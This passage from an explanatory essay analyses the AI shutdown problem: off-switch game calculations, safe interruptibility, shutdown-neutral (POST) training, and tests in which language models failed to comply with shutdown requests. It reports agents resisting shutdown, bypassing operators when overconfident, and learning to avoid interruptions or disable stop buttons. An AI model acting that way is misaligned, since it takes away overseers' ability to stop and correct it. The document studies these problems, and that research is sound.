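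In this game, only false stops, where the person blocks a good deletion, can give the agent a reason to bypass the person. If the person never blocks a good deletion but allows a bad one with probability $e$, deferring is worth $7 - 6e$, which is never less than acting without asking, even if the person approves everything. If the person instead allows no bad deletions but blocks good ones with probability $e$, deferring is worth $7 - 7e$, and acting without asking becomes better once $e$ exceeds about 86%.

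### When the agent is certain and wrong

An agent that is certain the deletion is worth +10 gains nothing by deferring. Acting is worth 10, and deferring is worth $10(1-\varepsilon)$, which is the same if the person never errs and less otherwise. For an agent that thinks the deletion is good with probability $p$, deferring is better than acting when

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon} < \frac{2(1-p)}{p}.$$

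| Agent's confidence that deletion is good | Value of acting, as the agent sees it | Highest error rate at which it would defer |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 46% |
| 90% | 7 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 2% |
| 99.9% | 9.97 | 0.2% |
| 100% | 10 | 0% |

Suppose an agent is 99% confident that a folder is safe to delete, but 30% of such folders actually hold the only copy of something. The person errs 5% of the time. The agent expects 9.7 from acting and about 9.4 from deferring, so it deletes the folder without asking. At the true 30% rate, acting is worth 1 and deferring 6.35, so the agent loses more than 5 units per decision, judged by the goal it is trying to serve. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same problem, in which an agent that is too certain of what a person wants, and knows the person to be irrational, has less reason to allow a shutdown.

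An agent is sometimes right to ignore a person's decision to stop it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch. But an overconfident agent would treat a competent adult like the toddler. Agents are persistently optimistic about finishing within a budget, which suggests that their confidence is not a safe basis for deciding whether to let somebody stop them.

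### Learning as if no interruption will happen again

An agent may also learn to avoid interruptions because they reduce its reward. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and whenever the robot is outside in the rain, somebody switches it off and carries it in. If the robot treats these interruptions as part of the task, its average reward for going outside is only 0.5, so it learns to stay indoors. In other settings, an agent might learn to disable the button used to interrupt it.

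Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, it learns to act as if nobody will interrupt it again. It still stops when interrupted, because the interruption temporarily replaces its chosen actions with others, such as standing still. But its estimates of each action's value eventually match those it would have learned without interruptions.

Whether this happens can depend on one term in the learning rule. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard algorithms that estimate $Q(s,a)$, the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$. Their update targets are

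$$\text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a'), \qquad \text{Sarsa: } r + \gamma\, Q(s', a_{\text{next}}).$$

Q-learning uses the best action available in the next state, even if an interruption forces the agent to do something else, whereas Sarsa uses the action the agent actually takes next, including a forced one.

In one example, action A gives a reward of 1 but leads to a state where an operator can interrupt the agent and force it to take an action with a reward of 0. Action B gives a reward of 0.9 and avoids that state. With a discount factor of 0.5, always choosing A would be worth 2 without interruptions, and always choosing B is worth 1.8. If interruptions take effect at least half the time, A's value falls below 1.75. Sarsa learns this lower value and switches to B, so the agent avoids the state where the operator can interrupt it. With Q-learning, the estimated value of A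 remains 2. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if its update uses an action sampled from the agent's own policy instead of the forced one.

The proofs for these algorithms require a finite number of states, bounded rewards, suitable learning rates and an agent that tries every action in every state infinitely often. To allow this exploration, interruptions can't always take effect at first, although the probability that they do can rise towards 1. An operator would want an emergency stop to work every time, even if that limited the agent's exploration.

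The agent must also be able to reach every state from every other state, which rules out absorbing states. These proofs therefore cover a robot that somebody carries indoors and restarts, but not permanent removal or the loss of the only copy of a file. Orseau and Armstrong prove a weaker result for an idealised agent in environments where mistakes can be permanent. That agent cannot be computed, its environments contain no randomness, and the guarantee covers only its average performance over time.

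The proofs don't cover policy-search methods, which adjust an agent's behaviour directly, and Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether these methods are easy to make safe. Group Relative Policy Optimization, used earlier to illustrate how language-model agents are trained, is one of them. If interrupted runs are scored as zero, training can teach the agent to avoid whatever led to the interruption, including being visible to the operator. Leaving interrupted runs out of the update can also bias training. If staff halt the agent whenever it picks a folder that holds invoices, only its successful deletions remain in the data, so deleting unknown folders looks safe.

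Safe interruptibility also assumes that the reward function is already correct. If an operator stops the refund agent because it has misunderstood the returns policy, the agent should learn from the stop. If its learning ignores interruptions, it will try the same refund again. But in the off-switch game, a stop is useful to the agent because it is evidence of a mistake. A designer therefore has to decide which stops the agent should learn from, so that a correction changes its behaviour and a shutdown for maintenance does not.

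An agent that knows it will be shut down at 2 a.m. should finish or secure its work first. Orseau and Armstrong say scheduled shutdowns like this may require a completely different solution. In *Interruptibility*, Yudkowsky (2017) treats the ability to interrupt an agent as one part of corrigibility, the broader problem of building an agent that lets its creators correct their mistakes.

### Agents with no preference about how long they run

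A 2024 theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, which Thorstad examines in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, concerns an agent that can leave a shutdown button alone or make it more or less likely that somebody presses it. Under six assumptions, the agent will try to prevent a shutdown if it prefers what it expects to happen without one, and will try to cause a shutdown if it has the opposite preference.

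Thornley's solution is to train agents that have no preference between shorter and longer runs. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) calls this condition Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. A trajectory is everything that happens in a run. An agent that satisfies POST would rather clean three folders in ten steps than two in ten steps, but it has no preference between cleaning three in ten steps and nine in fifty.

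Lacking a preference is different from valuing two outcomes equally. If the agent valued the two runs equally, adding a fourth folder to the ten-step run would make the agent prefer that run. Under POST, the agent still has no preference, because the runs still differ in length. A small bonus therefore can't make it prefer longer or shorter runs. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* argues that such an agent would plausibly not spend resources on changing how long it runs, including by resisting shutdown.

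The training method reduces an agent's reward if it repeatedly chooses runs of the same length. The aim is to make the agent both neutral and useful. If $\Pr(l)$ is the probability that it chooses length $l$, its neutrality is

$$-\sum_l \Pr(l)\log_2 \Pr(l).$$

With two possible run lengths, neutrality is 1 if the agent chooses each half the time, 0.47 if it chooses one 90% of the time, and 0 if it always chooses the same one. Usefulness is the agent's score divided by the best possible score for the length of run it gets. In the first tests, simple agents that collected coins on small grids learned to be both neutral and useful.

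Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extended the tests to neural-network agents and to two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They also gave the language models a kind of choice that was not in the training, in which a model could pay a cost to influence when a shutdown occurred. The summary of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports these results:

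| Model | Average probability of influencing shutdown, before and after training | Prompts where influencing it was the likeliest choice, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.62 → 0.30 | 59% → 1% |
| Llama | 0.42 → 0.23 | 53% → 0% |

How well the training worked depends on how the model chooses. If it always picks its most likely option, the training almost eliminated the problem. If it samples from its probabilities, Qwen would still give something up to influence the shutdown about three times in ten, and would have an 83% chance of doing so at least once in five independent choices. Both models are also small, and an agent with more tools and longer tasks might behave differently.

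Thorstad's main objection is that POST makes agents less capable. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short game, or press a button to extend the game and collect two. An ordinary agent extends the game and gets two coins. A neutral agent extends it half the time and averages 1.5 coins. If the long game offered 100 coins, the neutral agent would average about 50. Yet it counts as fully useful because it does as well as possible at each length. Thorstad compares this reasoning to that of someone who argues that they will be better off not paying their taxes whether or not they go to jail, and forgets that not paying makes jail more likely.

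Cullen and colleagues recognise that their measure of usefulness differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense. The loss of ordinary usefulness is largest when the agent can control how long it runs. If the harness decides how long the agent runs, a neutral agent can still do as well as possible in the time it gets, but it may have little reason to prevent an accidental crash that would cut its work short.

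Thorstad also questions whether agents need this treatment. Thornley assumes that an agent doesn't intrinsically care whether it has interfered with the button. But an agent that respects people's wishes would care about interfering after somebody has asked it to stop. The request would also be evidence that continuing might do harm. Both replies require the agent to understand the request and give it enough weight, and a mistaken but confident agent may do neither. POST has the advantage of not requiring the agent to recognise its mistake.

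### What shutdown tests can show about motive

Some models have interfered with a shutdown in tests. These results show that the behaviour can occur and how often it occurs under particular conditions, but several motives could produce it. A model might interfere to finish its task, to protect its own existence or to follow an instruction it treats as more important. It might also interfere because it doubts that the shutdown order is genuine.

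Changing the instructions can help separate these explanations. Thorstad describes a follow-up to one widely discussed experiment, in which Google DeepMind researchers told three models exactly how to comply with the shutdown. The resistance disappeared, and it also disappeared when the researchers explained that a more capable system would replace the models. A model protecting its own existence should have resisted more after that explanation, so confusion about the instructions explains those results better. It may not explain every case, because one of the thirteen models in the original experiment still resisted about two thirds of the time after an attempt to make the instruction clearer.

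In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested whether doubts about a shutdown request's source affect compliance. They inserted requests into recorded runs and gave seven models a way to check that each one came from the real operator. The models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench Verified, 3.6% on the command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2, and 1.4% on recorded sessions with developers.

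In an earlier version of the test, which gave models no way to verify the source of a request, Claude Fable 5 failed to comply with 23% of genuine requests on Terminal-Bench 2, compared with none in the version with the check. It obeyed only one of 32 false requests hidden in files and other data. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to comply with 4% of genuine requests but obeyed 26 of the 32 false ones. Without the check, a model that accepts any request as genuine can look obedient, and a careful model can look resistant. The two versions also differed in other ways, such as how many points in each run they tested, so the check may not account for the whole change.

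Biyani and colleagues also had another model classify the reasons that agents gave when they did not comply:

| Stated reason | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2 | Developer sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request seems suspicious | 7.8% | 38.6% | 20.7% |
| The task comes first | 12.0% | 22.0% | 25.8% |
| The work is nearly finished | 14.4% | 5.4% | 8.0% |
| Agrees to stop but selects "defer" | 1.8% | 0% | 18.5% |
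| No reason given | 52.1% | 23.9% | 9.1% |

The remaining responses gave other reasons. Some of the failures look like mistakes in using the controls, since an agent that agrees to stop but selects "defer" may not be resisting. Doubt about the source of the request can't explain all the others, because in the developer sessions 60.8% of the non-compliant responses came after the agent had confirmed that the request was genuine.

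Biyani and colleagues caution that these labels do not establish an agent's motivation. A model's explanation is more text from the same model and may not describe what caused the behaviour. A model may also behave differently if it detects a test. Four models complied in every developer session, but the 3,000 tests of each model reused only 50 sessions. If the outcome depended mainly on the session, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate would be about 6%, not the 0.1% that 3,000 independent tests would give.

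A more informative test of motive would change what the agent loses by stopping while keeping the request equally clear and credible. If an agent resists because shutdown takes away its options, it should resist permanent removal more than a pause, and resist less when it has little left to do. On SWE-bench Verified, non-compliance instead rose from 0.3% near the start of the recorded runs to 1.2% near the end, where more agents said they had almost finished. On Terminal-Bench 2, one model's resistance did fall as the runs went on, from 21.6% to 2.9% for Qwen 3.8 27B, but largely because the model described fewer of the later requests as suspicious.
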